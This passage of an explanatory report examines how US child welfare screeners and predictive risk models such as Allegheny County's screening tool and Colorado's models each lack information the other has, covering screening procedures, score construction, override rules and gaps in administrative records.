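# Information asymmetry between child welfare caseworkers and predictive risk models

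## How are reports of child maltreatment screened, and where does a risk score come in?

Child protection agencies in the United States receive reports of suspected abuse and neglect, investigate some of them, and in the most serious cases ask a court to place a child outside the home. Each report is called a referral and may name several children. Agencies do not have the staff to visit every family, so a screener, who may be one worker, a supervisor or a team, sorts the referrals first. The screener either screens a referral in, which sends it to an investigator, or screens it out, which closes it without an investigation. In some places the screener also sees a score from a predictive risk model, a statistical model that uses government records to estimate how likely a child is to experience a particular outcome, usually removal from home. The caller's account and those records contain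 different information, and researchers have studied for about ten years how well people combine them.

Agencies received 4.365 million referrals in the fiscal year that ended in September 2024 and screened in 47.1% of them, according to federal figures in Child Welfare Monitor's *Child maltreatment 2024 did abuse and neglect really decline* (2026).

### From the call to the decision

Professionals made 70.9% of the referrals that agencies screened in during 2023, according to the Children's Bureau's *Child Maltreatment 2023*, a yearly federal compilation of state data. Relatives, other members of the community and anonymous reporters made much of the rest. Many of the professionals are mandated reporters, such as teachers, doctors and police officers, who are required by law to report suspected maltreatment. *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State* (Haim and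 Vaithianathan, 2026), a study of a large county in the western United States, points out that mandated reporters may pass on every hint of trouble because of concern about their own liability.

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, was the first place to give its screeners a predictive risk model. Callers there reach either a state or a county hotline, according to the process diagram in *Soliciting Stakeholders' Fairness Notions in Child Maltreatment Predictive Systems* (2021). *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024), by the county's Department of Human Services (DHS), describes the next steps. The call screening unit records the incident, the alleged victim, the alleged perpetrator and other people involved, checks the details with the caller and against official data, and adds any relevant household members who are missing.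 Staff then look up the names in the county's Data Warehouse, which links records from several public services. They run the model only after the referral is complete.

Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems*, explain that Pennsylvania's state staff put each referral into one of two classes. Child Protective Services (CPS) referrals allege abuse as state statute defines it, mostly physical or sexual. The law requires the county to investigate all of them, so the screener has no decision to make. General Protective Services (GPS) referrals mainly allege neglect, and the county may choose whether to investigate. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) listed inappropriate supervision, unsanitary living conditions, truancy and a parent's substance abuse as typical GPS matters, and said such calls are sometimes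 mainly about poverty. The model produces a score for both classes, but screeners use it only for GPS referrals.

GPS referrals make up 85% of the sample that Rittenhouse and colleagues analysed. The true share is probably lower, because their GPS data go back to 2010 but their CPS data only to 2015, as the county had expunged the older files. The discretionary GPS referrals were about as likely as CPS referrals to lead to the removal of at least one child within three months (5.4% against 5.3%), even though the county investigated fewer than half of the GPS referrals and nearly all of the CPS referrals.

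In the western county that Haim and Vaithianathan studied, a hotline supervisor sorts calls first. The supervisor sends emergencies, such as an infant locked in a car, straight to an on-duty caseworker or the police, and dismisses or redirects calls that plainly allege no abuse or neglect. Most of the remaining calls go to a screening team. State rules set the conditions for team review, such as a child under six in the home or repeated recent referrals. About a quarter of all hotline calls do not meet these conditions, and the supervisor decides those after consulting a colleague. The state requires a formal investigation for some allegations, including sexual abuse. A risk score therefore bears on the large middle group of referrals, where the danger is neither obvious nor plainly absent and the law does not already determine the response.

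After a report is screened in, an investigator visits the home and speaks to the family and to people such as teachers. In Allegheny, the investigator has 60 days to reach a conclusion. The investigator and a supervisor may then close the matter or open a case, which can mean monitoring, voluntary or compulsory services or, often as a last resort, a court-ordered removal. Allegheny's investigators never see the risk score. In the county Haim and Vaithianathan studied, the screening team also chooses between an informal family assessment and a formal investigation, which must end in a finding. The first meeting with the child must take place within three or five days.

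A screen-out usually ends the agency's contact with the family. Grimon and Mills (2026), in *Better Together*, a randomised trial in a large Colorado county, report that the agency there sometimes sends a family visitor, offers voluntary services or involves the police. Otherwise the family hears nothing and often never learns that anyone called. Screeners also tend not to learn what happens next. Rittenhouse and colleagues note that before Allegheny introduced its model, call screeners did not find out what happened to the families they had screened in or out, except in very rare cases of a death or near-death. This gives screeners little chance to learn from their mistakes, which is one reason not to assume that long experience means good judgement.

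### One screener or a team of five

In Allegheny, a call screener makes a recommendation, which a supervisor reviews and approves. The office handles more than 80 such decisions a day. Until August 2016, screeners relied on professional judgement alone. They could open the Data Warehouse, and the county expected them to. But the county gave them little guidance on how to use what they found and could not confirm that they had looked. Screeners and supervisors told Rittenhouse and colleagues that they concentrated on the child's age and the allegation.

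In the Colorado trial county, which Allegheny County DHS identifies as Larimer County, a hotline worker writes down the allegation, and for most referrals a team decides the following weekday morning whether to screen it in. Three or four teams of about five people meet each day, drawn from a pool of about 170 workers over the trial. One member looks up a data source while another types notes into a shared document. Someone reads the full account of the call aloud. Then one worker, typically the supervisor, checks the score, and the team discusses the referral until everyone agrees. The teams screened in about 30% of referrals, compared with 44% of GPS referrals in Allegheny between 2010 and 2019.

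An Allegheny screener belongs to the unit that spoke to the caller and can check details at the source. A Colorado team works from someone else's written summary, but has several people who might notice anything odd in it. Findings from one arrangement may therefore not apply to the other.

Both kinds of screener work fast. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues transcribed 41 team meetings in Douglas County, Colorado, covering 207 referrals, for *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026). The teams spent an average of 12 minutes on each referral, including about three on the family's history, four and a half on the new report and just under three on discussion. Teams with access to the score were told to open it only after that first discussion. Researchers who visited a Colorado county for *Sibyl* (2021), a study of how to make model predictions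 more usable, saw a faster routine, with five to ten minutes of screening and a decision after one or two minutes of discussion.

### What the score is

To build such a model, developers take several years of old referrals, identify which children a court later removed from home, and fit a statistical formula that predicts removal from the records available at the time of the call. The model in the Colorado trial county was trained on roughly 500,000 child-referrals (one child on one referral) from 2010 to 2014, and the first Allegheny Family Screening Tool (AFST) on nearly 77,000 referrals from the same years. The Colorado model uses LASSO logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, with a penalty that discards weak predictors. Allegheny switched to the same method in 2018. Most of the Colorado model's predictive power comes from a household's past contact with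 child protection. Neither model uses race as an input.

Both now predict removal within two years of the referral. Removal depends on what investigators find and what a judge decides, so it is not the same as maltreatment. Grimon and Mills defend the choice by arguing that removal is one of the firmer signs of severe concern in an agency's own files. Allegheny at first also used a second model, which predicted whether a child whose referral was screened out would be referred again. The county dropped it because a high score could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect.

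The developers sort each child's predicted probability into one of twenty bands, from 1 for the children least likely to be removed to 20 for those most likely. Every child in the household gets a score. Allegheny's screeners see only the highest, while Colorado's display lists them all but shows the highest most prominently. Allegheny County DHS's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019) gives an example from when the tool used two models. An older child scores 12 for placement and 15 for re-referral, a younger child scores 7 and 11, and the screener sees 15. One child's record can therefore determine the score shown for a referral that is mainly about a sibling.

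A score is a rank, but it is easy to misread as a probability. In the trial county, the chance of removal from home within two years was below 0.5% for a score of 1, 14% for a score of 15, and 48% for a score of 20. The chance rises far more between 15 and 20 than between 1 and 15, yet slightly more than half of the children who score 20 would still be expected to stay at home. The same score can also mean a different chance in another county, as a 20 in Douglas County meant 35%. The displays in both counties included the percentages, but the teams discussed only the score from 1 to 20.

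Developers usually summarise a model's accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that, given one random child who was later removed and one who was not, the model gives the removed child the higher score. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. Grimon and Mills report 0.76 for the trial county, and Haim and Vaithianathan report 0.762 for theirs, so about three in four such pairs are ranked correctly. Allegheny's figure was 0.72 in a 2019 internal report. Its model used more kinds of data, but the Colorado model was trained on data from a whole state.

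That is useful accuracy, though some way from certainty, and it concerns removal only. Grimon and Mills also checked the scores against hospital records that the developers did not have, and found that children with higher scores went on to have more hospital visits of the kinds associated with maltreatment. So the ranking picks up more than an agency's own habits of removal. It still leaves open whether an investigation would do a particular child any good. (Vaithianathan, a co-author of two of the studies above, led the development of both the Allegheny and the Colorado models, and Putnam-Hornstein worked on Allegheny's. Grimon and Mills ran their trial within a research programme that the two of them lead.)

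### What counts as an override

The score does not settle the screening decision in any of these counties. Managers in the trial county encouraged teams to consult it but left the decision to them. The teams' notes record a score in at least 73% of the cases where one was available. An override in that county is a decision that goes against the score, such as screening out a referral that scored 19 or screening in one that scored 2. No sharp line separates overrides from other decisions, and a score of 11 gives little indication either way.

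Allegheny has a stricter version, because its software sets a default at both ends of the scale. If the score is 18 or higher and the household has a child under 16, the screener sees a "high-risk protocol" notice instead of the number, and the referral defaults to a screen-in. If the score is 12 or lower and every child is at least seven, a "low-risk protocol" notice appears and the default is a screen-out. The county added the low-risk protocol in late 2018 and has since widened it. According to Rittenhouse and colleagues, a supervisor must explicitly approve a screen-out against the high-risk protocol, but a screen-in against the low-risk protocol needs no such approval. When neither protocol applies, the screener sees the number and there is no default.

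Supervisors regularly override the defaults. In an early study summarised by Allegheny County DHS, they overrode about a quarter of the screen-ins that the tool labelled mandatory at the time.

### Where agencies use such tools

Allegheny County has used its tool since August 2016, and Allegheny County DHS's web page *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* still describes it as part of everyday screening. In April 2024 the county listed Los Angeles County in California and Larimer, Arapahoe and Douglas counties in Colorado as other users, though that may have changed. Eiermann and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that many US counties, including most major metropolitan areas, use new technologies of this broad kind, though not necessarily at the hotline. Oregon halted its tool and California's state agency dropped plans for one, both at least partly because of concerns about racial equity.

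### Information missing on both sides

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes the problem that Allegheny County wanted the score to solve. The administrative records on a referral contain hundreds of data elements. Screeners are allowed to see everything that goes into the score, but they have a queue of calls and no time to read it all, and they lack a reliable way to weigh it. The county meant the score to help when the call itself gave little or inconclusive information.

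The model's gap is different because the missing facts never reach it. In the trial county, the model does not use the current allegation, and the text of new referrals does not go to the state servers where it runs. Haim and Vaithianathan's county also left out the current referral by design. But the law asks screeners to judge the current allegation. The trial county's training illustrated this with two cases. In one, a child with no history and a clear allegation of sexual abuse may get a low score, but state law still requires an investigation. In the other, a child with a long history will probably get a high score, but the agency should not investigate if the new allegation, taken as true, would not amount to abuse or neglect.

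In both of those cases, the screener is right to override the score. But a screener can also override it mistakenly, by giving too much weight to a vivid detail or missing a pattern spread over years of old records, and the agency's data don't distinguish mistaken overrides from sound ones. Whether screeners and a model can do better together than either alone depends largely on how often the screener has a relevant fact that the model lacks, and on how the screener uses it.

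## What do screeners know about a report that the model does not?

Most of what a screener knows and a model lacks comes from the allegation narrative, the caller's account of what is happening now. Grimon and Mills could not get transcripts of the calls in their Colorado trial county, but they did get the notes that teams typed while discussing each referral. They print six examples, with names removed, beside each team's decision. The notes are hurried and full of gaps, but they give a fair idea of how varied the facts missing from the model are. Researchers use "unobservable" for a fact that is relevant to the outcome but is not among the model's inputs, even if the screener can observe it.

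### Facts that reach only the screener

Two notes describe incidents that did not enter the score. The first describes a home with firearms that were possibly loaded and unlocked, where someone had threatened to kill another person and reached for a gun. The team screened that referral in as high priority. The second concerns a caregiver arrested for driving under the influence after an accident with an unrestrained child in the car, which the team screened in as low priority.

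Under the county's written guide for sorting allegations, a referral's priority often depends on details of this kind. A deliberate third-degree burn puts a referral on the high-priority track, while a first- or second-degree burn puts it on the lower one. If a child steps into an incident of domestic violence, the track depends on whether the child got hurt. Urgency matters too, and the score can arrive too late for urgent cases. In Douglas County, the state's computer system matches new referrals to old records overnight, so the score isn't ready until the next day and workers decide the urgent cases without it (Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues, 2019, *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*).

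A screener also learns who is calling and can guess why. In one of the trial county's notes, the reporter had heard that an adult had a criminal history and had once used heroin. The reporter had first called another organisation, which said to call child protection. The team found no current concern and closed the referral. Nothing in the published summary of Douglas County's inputs identifies the caller, and a count of past referrals is the same whether five teachers called once each or one angry former partner called five times. According to Allegheny County DHS, a high score from its discarded model of repeat referrals could reflect a custody dispute or some other situation that prompts frequent calls about the same issue.

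Custody and recent changes at home often come up together. Another note describes home-schooled children who were staying with their father three weeks after their parents separated. The father said that the mother was bipolar and needed medication, and the mother had admitted to throwing things in the past. The team wrote that there was no allegation of abuse or neglect, only custody issues, and closed the referral without services. The separation may have taken the children away from the shouting, but it may also have given the father a reason to exaggerate. Allegheny's second model had an input for whether the child lived in the mother's household, but a yes-or-no field cannot show that the arrangement is three weeks old and in dispute.

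When teams in the trial had no score, the notes mentioned siblings or custody for 59% of children and used words about time or urgency, such as "new", "prior" or "immediate", for 65%. These figures overstate how much of the discussion drew on information the model lacks, since siblings and past referrals are also in the records.

Follow-up calls can fill some of the gaps. In the note about the reporter who had heard of heroin use, the team did not know how much the father drank or whether a safe was locked. Someone could ask the caller about both. Gaps like these are common. The notes for 52% of the children in the trial contained a question mark or a word such as "unknown" or "unclear".

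A follow-up call can also change the score itself, because Allegheny's screeners add missing household members before they run the tool, and the model uses the records of everyone on the referral. Suppose a caller mentions, only when asked, that the mother's new partner has moved in. Once the screener adds him, his jail and child welfare records can affect the score, which would have left him out if the screener hadn't asked. The model receives only his name and role from what the screener learned on the call.

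Other facts matter more for legal reasons than for assessing risk. In one of the trial county's examples, the three children scored 8, 2 and 1. The team noted that there were no marks or bruises and that the family had already used a crisis centre. It decided the allegation did not meet the criteria for abuse or neglect, and offered voluntary services. Haim and Vaithianathan explain that the legal basis for intervening is conduct that harms a child or creates a substantial risk of imminent harm. Predicting removal without using any facts from the current narrative cannot fully match that standard.

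Allegheny's screeners have told researchers that they use details of the allegation to build an explanation of each case and then decide how much to rely on the score.

### How far the current allegation enters each model

Allegheny's first model, in use from August 2016 to November 2018, did not include the allegation among its inputs. In its report on the second version, Allegheny County DHS conceded that this might have made the score less plausible to screeners, who were used to relying on the allegation.

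The second version added the current allegation, but only as yes-or-no flags. The published list of inputs has 14 of these flags, including truancy, caregiver substance abuse, sexual abuse or exploitation, "Imminent Risks" and one called simply "Neglect". Another seven inputs count a child's earlier referrals by kind of allegation. The two sets do not match. For example, earlier referrals for medical neglect count towards the score, but the list has no flag for medical neglect on the current referral. The developers may have tried such a flag and the LASSO penalty may have removed it. The list does not show how much an allegation of sexual abuse changes the score, and the county releases the weights only on request.

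The same model uses a few other facts about the call, such as whether the alleged victim is an infant, whether the referral names a parent or an alleged perpetrator, and whether it came in before noon.

It is less clear what later versions do. Rittenhouse and colleagues report that the county updated the second model in January 2019 because the available data had changed, and they treat a third version as in use from July 2019. Their short description of its data lists past referrals, courts, jail, other county systems and birth records, but not the current allegation. However, they refer readers to an older methodology report for a full list of inputs, which suggests the list had not changed much. The county's current web page mentions only integrated data from the Data Warehouse. The third version probably kept the flags in some form, but neither source confirms this.

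The Colorado models count allegations from past referrals but not the current one. In the trial county, the developers could not have used the text of new referrals because they did all the processing on the state servers, which never receive that text. Grimon and Mills add that the partner agency kept the inputs narrow on purpose.

Douglas County's model is a partial exception, because 26 of its candidate inputs come from the current referral. They count the victims, other children, parents and alleged perpetrators named in the call, and record whether the child is an alleged victim or a sibling. One input marks "Youth-in-Crisis" referrals, which go straight to a supervisor. This is the closest the model has to a reason for the call. According to Vaithianathan and colleagues, trainers told staff that the scores would not reflect anything about the current allegations, or whether they met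 the threshold for opening a case. That is accurate for the allegations, but the scores can reflect other details of the referral.

### What a category such as "neglect" leaves out

Even a model with allegation flags receives very little of what the caller said. Three-quarters of the referrals in the Colorado trial included at least one allegation of neglect, so that category alone barely distinguishes one referral from another. The trial county's guide lists 22 situations under neglect, nine of them on the high-priority track. Those nine include abandoning a child, exposing a child to the manufacture of methamphetamine and withholding medical care when a child's life is in danger. The lower-priority track includes educational neglect, poor housing conditions and throwing things near a child.

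Allegheny has separate flags for truancy, inadequate housing and caregiver substance abuse, so its flags would distinguish some of these. But they would not record how serious the problem is or how the caller learned of it. A flag for physical maltreatment has the same value whether a teacher saw a bruise this morning or a neighbour heard about one last month. A screener would, and should, treat those two calls very differently.

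Researchers who study screening decisions usually have the same limited information. Rittenhouse and colleagues adjust for the categories of allegation and reporter, and Grimon and Mills had categories and team notes. If two referrals have the same score and category but a screener investigates only one, the decisions look inconsistent in the data, even though the calls may have been very different.

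### The two training cases

The trial county's training case about sexual abuse involves a child with no history. Families without a history made up 29% of the sample in Grimon and Mills. Their inputs on past contact are empty, so the score depends on weaker ones such as age. A low score is then a reasonable summary of the records, since few children with records like these end up in foster care. But the caller's allegation outweighs the records, and the county's guide puts every allegation of sexual abuse within the family on the high-priority track.

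An allegation flag like Allegheny's would make the score look more sensible in this case but would rarely change the decision, because the law in both states requires an investigation anyway.

The training case about a family with a long history is harder. Suppose the caller says the house is untidy and the children stay up late. Even if this is true, it is not abuse or neglect, so the team should not send an investigator. The high score may still be right, and these children may well enter foster care within two years. The screener's knowledge of the allegation does little to lower that risk, but it limits what the agency may do. Grimon and Mills note that agencies in this setting must have evidence other than the score before they investigate.

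When a screener overrides the model because of a fact that changes the estimate of danger, such as a loaded gun, later outcomes can in principle show whether the screener weighed it well. But suppose the team screens out a report because it doesn't meet the legal threshold, and a court removes the child a year later. If a study uses removals to measure whether decisions were right, the screen-out will count as a mistake, even though the team applied the law correctly.

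Practice may also be less strict than the training case implies. While planning its tool, Douglas County considered whether investigators should see the score. Vaithianathan and colleagues report one argument for showing it, which was that a team might screen in a referral with a seemingly innocuous allegation because the score was high, and the investigator would then wonder why. So the planners expected the score to change some decisions even when the call itself gave little cause for concern.

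### When the caller is wrong

Private information helps only if it is roughly true, and callers can be mistaken, biased or dishonest. Reliability may vary with the type of reporter. A police officer may have been in the home, and a relative may know the family well but have a stake in the outcome. In Douglas County, police made 24% of referrals, schools 23%, parents and other family members 10%, and health providers less than 5%.

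There is little direct evidence on how much these differences matter. Fear of liability gives mandated reporters an incentive to report, but Haim and Vaithianathan do not measure its effect, and an overcautious report can still be true. The screener can allow for caution by asking what the teacher saw.

Research on doctors gives firmer grounds for concern. Rittenhouse and colleagues cite studies from 1985 to 2002 which found that physicians may be more likely to report possible abuse if the child is Black, and more likely to overlook it if the child is white. They also cite more recent work that attributes most of the racial disparity in child protection to real differences in risk, and both could be true. Allegheny County DHS reports that the incoming referral is the most racially disproportionate step in its process, so any bias among callers is present before screening begins.

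A model that doesn't use the narrative has some protection against false accounts, which Haim and Vaithianathan count as an advantage of predictive risk models. This protection is temporary, because a call becomes part of the family's history once the agency logs it. Allegheny's second model counts a child's referrals over the past 90, 365 and 548 days, and Douglas County's developers prepared 93 inputs on past referrals. A malicious call that doesn't affect today's score can therefore affect the score on the next call. A screener who reads the old referral may recognise the same quarrel, but the model's count includes it like any other referral.

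Screeners can also misjudge an account that is true. One of the trial county's notes includes a concern that someone threw a child down the stairs, a reminder to keep the family's "cultural situation" in mind, and the observation that there was "no fear of going home". The team screened the referral out and sent an informal visitor. The excerpt is too short to show whether the team had good reasons. Still, a child's lack of fear is weak evidence of safety, though it can feel decisive in a discussion that lasts a few minutes.

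Better figures on reporters' accuracy would be hard to produce from agency files. An agency learns mainly by investigating whether a caller was right, and screeners choose which calls to investigate partly based on who made them. If screeners trust police officers and investigate even their vaguest reports, but investigate relatives' reports only when the details are alarming, then relatives could look more reliable than they are.

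## What does the model take from government records that screeners cannot realistically review?

Risk scores draw on records that agencies made for other purposes, such as booking someone into jail or paying for a birth. In the counties with good evidence, screeners can open most of these records themselves, so they are limited less by access than by the time and judgement it takes to use them.

### What goes into the models

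In 2017, Allegheny's Data Warehouse held more than 640 million records on about a million people, according to the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette. The county's second model draws on five parts of it: child welfare, the county jail, juvenile probation, behavioural health (treatment for mental illness or addiction) and birth records. The developers built 451 candidate variables for each child from these records and the referral.

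Allegheny County DHS lists the variables that the final model uses. The child welfare variables count events such as confirmed allegations, opened cases and earlier placements over periods from 90 to 548 days. The jail variables include how many months a parent spent in jail in the past year and whether an alleged perpetrator has ever been in jail. The model also takes the mother's age and education from the birth record, as well as whether she smoked before the pregnancy and whether Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, paid for the delivery.

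The developers chose among the candidates with LASSO. The underlying formula gives each variable *x* a weight *b* and adds everything up to get the chance of removal, *p*:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_0 + b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots + b_{451}x_{451}$$

Ordinary logistic regression picks the weights that best fit the past cases. With hundreds of overlapping variables, it also tends to fit coincidences that won't recur. LASSO discourages this by charging for every weight. It minimises

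$$-\log L(b) + \lambda\left(|b_1| + |b_2| + \dots + |b_{451}|\right)$$

where *L(b)* is the probability that the formula gives to the outcomes that actually occurred, and λ sets the size of the charge. A variable keeps its weight only if it improves the fit by more than it costs, so many weights end up at exactly zero. To tune the model, the developers split their training cases into ten parts, and repeatedly fitted the formula on nine and tested it on the tenth.

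The final model kept 126 variables. On cases held back from training, it had an AUC of 0.76, compared with 0.72 in the county's internal report from the same year and 0.64 for ordinary logistic regression.

The models in the western states use fewer kinds of record. Haim and Vaithianathan count 460 features, or variables, in their county's model, and Grimon and Mills mention "several hundred" in the model for the Colorado trial county. Both sets cover demographics, the household's past contact with child protection, and limited data on social services. Neither description mentions jail, treatment or birth records.

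The count of 460 may include features that LASSO later discarded, so it is better compared with Allegheny's 451 than with its 126. It is also a poor measure of how much information a model has, because many variables restate the same fact. For example, Allegheny's final list includes a parent's jail time over the past year as both a number and a percentage of months.

### From a household to one number

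When an Allegheny screener runs the tool, the software looks up everyone on the referral and sorts their records by role: the child it is scoring, other alleged victims, other children, parents and alleged perpetrators. It then fills in the 126 variables, applies the weights, and converts the result into a score from 1 to 20. It repeats this for each child and shows the screener the highest score, or a protocol notice instead.

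Some detail disappears before the software compares the children. One variable adds up the cases the agency opened on all the parents in the past 548 days, so two parents with one case each give the same total as one parent with two. A person can also have more than one role, so if the father is the alleged perpetrator, his months in jail count under both roles.

Showing only the highest score removes more information. The sample display from the Colorado trial county shows three children who score 16, 15 and 17. An Allegheny screener would see only the 17, and would see the same if the other two had scored 3 and 2. The screener cannot tell from the number whether it belongs to the baby or to a teenage brother on probation. Grimon and Mills report that siblings' scores are usually close, so this matters less often than it otherwise would, but the scores in one of their examples were 8, 2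 and 1.

Giving each referral the highest score among its children also makes high scores more common among referrals than among children. The scale is designed so that about 15% of children on referrals score 18 to 20. Yet when Allegheny launched the second model, 24% of referrals qualified for the high-risk protocol, which covers referrals scoring 18 or higher, except those with only older teenagers. This is probably because a referral with four children reaches 18 if any one of them does.

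### Are any of the records closed to screeners?

Before Allegheny County had a model, its screeners searched the Data Warehouse with a tool called Client View. *Frequently-Asked Questions* (2019), from the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, states that the county required them to review all the relevant information and pass it to a supervisor.

*Client View Training* (Bell and Loaney, 2022), a set of slides for county staff, lists what the tool contains. It includes all five of the second model's sources, among them mental health and drug and alcohol services. The slides describe access as "unrestricted and broad", but staff may look up only people for whom they have a work responsibility, and the county checks 100 random entries in the access log every quarter.

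The only closed category is drug and alcohol services, which the county's own staff can view but outside organisations that provide services for the county cannot. A later edition for those organisations, Bell and Loaney's *Client View Training* (2025), has the same restriction. The staff slides don't set out separate permissions for call screeners, but *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* describes Allegheny's call workers as having access to the administrative data from all these systems. They therefore appear to have access to all of the second model's sources.

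The Colorado trial supports the same conclusion. Workers could look up nearly everything the model used, before and during the trial, and the score only summarised that information.

Screeners can see some government records that the models do not use. Client View also shows school enrolment, housing support, public benefits, physical health and emergency dispatches, none of which are among the second model's sources. Teams in Haim and Vaithianathan's county check criminal history and family court disputes, which do not appear in the description of that model's features either.

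### Too little time

A typical referral in Allegheny takes 30 to 60 minutes to process. In the county Haim and Vaithianathan studied, a team has one hour for up to four referrals, or about 15 minutes each if there are four. When a team runs out of time, its lead supervisor decides the remaining referrals alone. In the Colorado trial county, only about a quarter of discussions lasted 15 minutes or more.

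If a team spent 15 minutes only on the model's 460 features, it would have about two seconds for each. This exaggerates the problem, because one glance at a list of past referrals covers dozens of features. But screeners also need time to find the right records. A Client View search can return several entries, and the screener has to pick the right person, open their records for each programme, and do the same for everyone else in the household.

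Some of these records also take work to interpret. Client View ties emergency dispatches to an address, so the police visits it lists may have involved previous tenants. If both police and an ambulance came, the same incident can appear twice.

In late 2017, Allegheny's call screening office had lost staff to turnover and medical leave while calls were increasing. According to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services, screeners who were short of time stopped following the full process. They sorted referrals into serious, possibly serious and probably not serious using the referral information alone, without first reviewing records or checking the risk score. Some referrals in the last group later turned out to have high scores, sometimes after a week or two. The county had no monitoring that would have caught this, and says it was lucky to notice.

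### No reliable way to weigh the records

Even with a whole afternoon to read every record on one referral, a screener could struggle to weigh them. Suppose the father spent two months in jail last year, the agency opened a case on the mother 14 months ago, and the toddler has had two referrals in the past 90 days. It isn't obvious which of these facts matters most, or whether the jail term should count for more if the father is the alleged perpetrator.

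The model's developers could estimate how much weight to give each entry in the records from about 32,000 past child-referrals with known outcomes. Screeners have only the cases they remember, and they usually never learned how those cases ended. Even ordinary logistic regression, a standard statistical method, did poorly at this task, with an AUC of 0.64. More staff would give screeners more time to read the records, but they still would not know how much weight to give each entry.

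Before the tool was introduced, screeners had access to the records but do not seem to have followed them closely. The county's researchers found that screeners had screened out one in four of the children the model would have put in its highest-risk group. They had screened in 48% of the lowest-risk cases, and only 1% of those led to a placement within two years. Some of these decisions were surely right, because the allegation can justify investigating a family with a clean record or not investigating one with a long record. But the allegation is unlikely to explain all of them.

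### What the records leave out or get wrong

Some families have almost no public record. Allegheny produces no score when it holds only demographic data on everyone in the referral, which was true of about 10% of referrals in April 2017. While the first model was in use, screeners investigated 23% of the referrals without a score, compared with 31% of those in the lowest score band. The unscored referrals may have been less serious, or screeners may have taken an empty record as a good sign.

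In the Colorado trial county, 9% of calls had no score because they were emergencies or evening calls that workers decided on before the overnight data transfer.

Partial records are harder to notice. The behavioural health data cover only publicly funded treatment, and the jail data cover only Allegheny's own jail. A parent who paid privately for addiction treatment, or who served a sentence in another county, may therefore look like a parent who did neither. When data are missing, the software sets the variable to zero. Many groups of variables include one that marks missing data, but this marker is more useful for a blank field on a birth certificate than for a jail stay the county never recorded. Poorer families depend more on public services, so their records are likely to be more complete.

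The model also loses access to some reports because Pennsylvania requires the county to expunge them. The county must expunge an unfounded report after about 16 months and a founded one after more than five years.

The county's matching software looks for people with more than one identity number, but it misses some, and the score then leaves out any records stored under the second number. The records used can also change if staff first list the mother's boyfriend as the perpetrator and later list the father. The jail variables for the alleged perpetrator then switch from the boyfriend's record to the father's.

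Allegheny's screeners commonly complained to evaluators that old information could make the score misrepresent a family's current circumstances. How long an event counts depends on the variable. Among the referral counts with a time limit, the longest goes back 548 days. Other variables have no cut-off, including the number of earlier referrals for certain kinds of allegation. There is also no cut-off for whether someone has ever been in the county jail, so a father who served a short term there ten years ago is still counted, even if he has stayed out of trouble since.

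The meaning of a field can change while the model is in use. After Allegheny launched its first model, the categories for behavioural health diagnoses changed, and some variables became much more or less common than in the training data. If a category that once covered only severe depression came to include mild cases, the model would give those cases the weight it had learned from severe ones. The county had no automatic check for such shifts and depended on analysts to spot them.

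The developers could not reconcile the old and new diagnoses, so they dropped most of the behavioural health variables from the second model. They kept only whether a person had ever received any such service and how many days had passed since the last one. The second model therefore cannot distinguish counselling for anxiety from a stay in a psychiatric hospital if both ended on the same day, though a screener who opens the file might be able to. The developers also dropped public benefits, because the current data no longer matched the old.

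A software fault also caused the first model to show some wrong scores. Its design called for about 1,000 variables, each with its own script, so staff who found a mistake had to correct every affected script separately.

### What has the score already counted?

Teams in the Colorado trial knew which kinds of data went into the score, but received no explanation of why a particular score was high or low. Under an agreement with the county, the developers have published the full set of features but not the subset that LASSO selected. In Allegheny, 89% of screeners in an early 2017 survey understood the content of the data sources. That knowledge helps, but it isn't enough for them to work out what produced a particular score, such as a 16.

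A screener might hear from a caller that the father has been in jail, find the jail record in Client View, and see a score of 16. The screener cannot tell from the score whether it already reflects the jail term. If it does, a screener who becomes more worried is counting the same fact twice. If the score omits the record because it is under a duplicate identity number, the extra worry is justified.

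A fact can affect the score without being on the list of variables, so guessing from the list is unreliable. The second model has no variable for public benefits, but it may partly count a family's low income through its variables for Medicaid payment for the birth and poverty rate. LASSO often keeps one of several overlapping variables and drops the rest, so the variable it keeps can partly stand in for the ones it drops.

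Receiving a service can affect a family's score in a surprising direction. Under the first model, receiving public benefits was associated with a lower score for 45% of families, compared with similar families who did not receive them. The county explains that the effect of a service depends on who received it and on its type, intensity, duration and recency.

More than 60% of surveyed Allegheny screeners rarely or never searched further after seeing a high score, mostly because the score already used the same data or because they had searched earlier. Repeating a search would waste time, but a screener who has not yet looked can use the records to see whose history might explain the score. Client View also now includes emergency dispatches and school enrolment, which the second model does not use.

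## How should a risk score be combined with facts the model has not seen?

Screeners often cannot tell which facts a risk score already reflects, so they have difficulty judging how far a new fact should change their view. Probability theory has an exact rule for this, and although no screener has the exact numbers to apply it, screeners can use it to see which judgements matter and where those judgements can go wrong.

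*Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2023) uses *X* for what the model receives, *Y* for the outcome it predicts, and *Z* for the unobservables, the facts the model does not see. Here, *X* is the administrative records, *Y* is removal within two years, and *Z* is only the unobservables that the screener learns from the call. The model estimates *P(Y | X)*, the chance of removal given the records, but the screener needs *P(Y | X, Z)*, the chance given both the records and the call.

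### From 14% to 39%

In the Colorado trial county, a score of 15 meant a 14% chance of removal. Suppose a team sees that score and has also heard a worrying detail from the caller that is not in the records. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, is simplest to apply with odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

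$$\frac{P(Y\mid X,Z)}{P(\text{not }Y\mid X,Z)}=\frac{P(Y\mid X)}{P(\text{not }Y\mid X)}\times\frac{P(Z\mid Y,X)}{P(Z\mid \text{not }Y,X)}$$

The first fraction on the right comes from the score. The last one is the likelihood ratio, which compares how common the detail is among children whom a court later removes with how common it is among children with the same records who stay at home.

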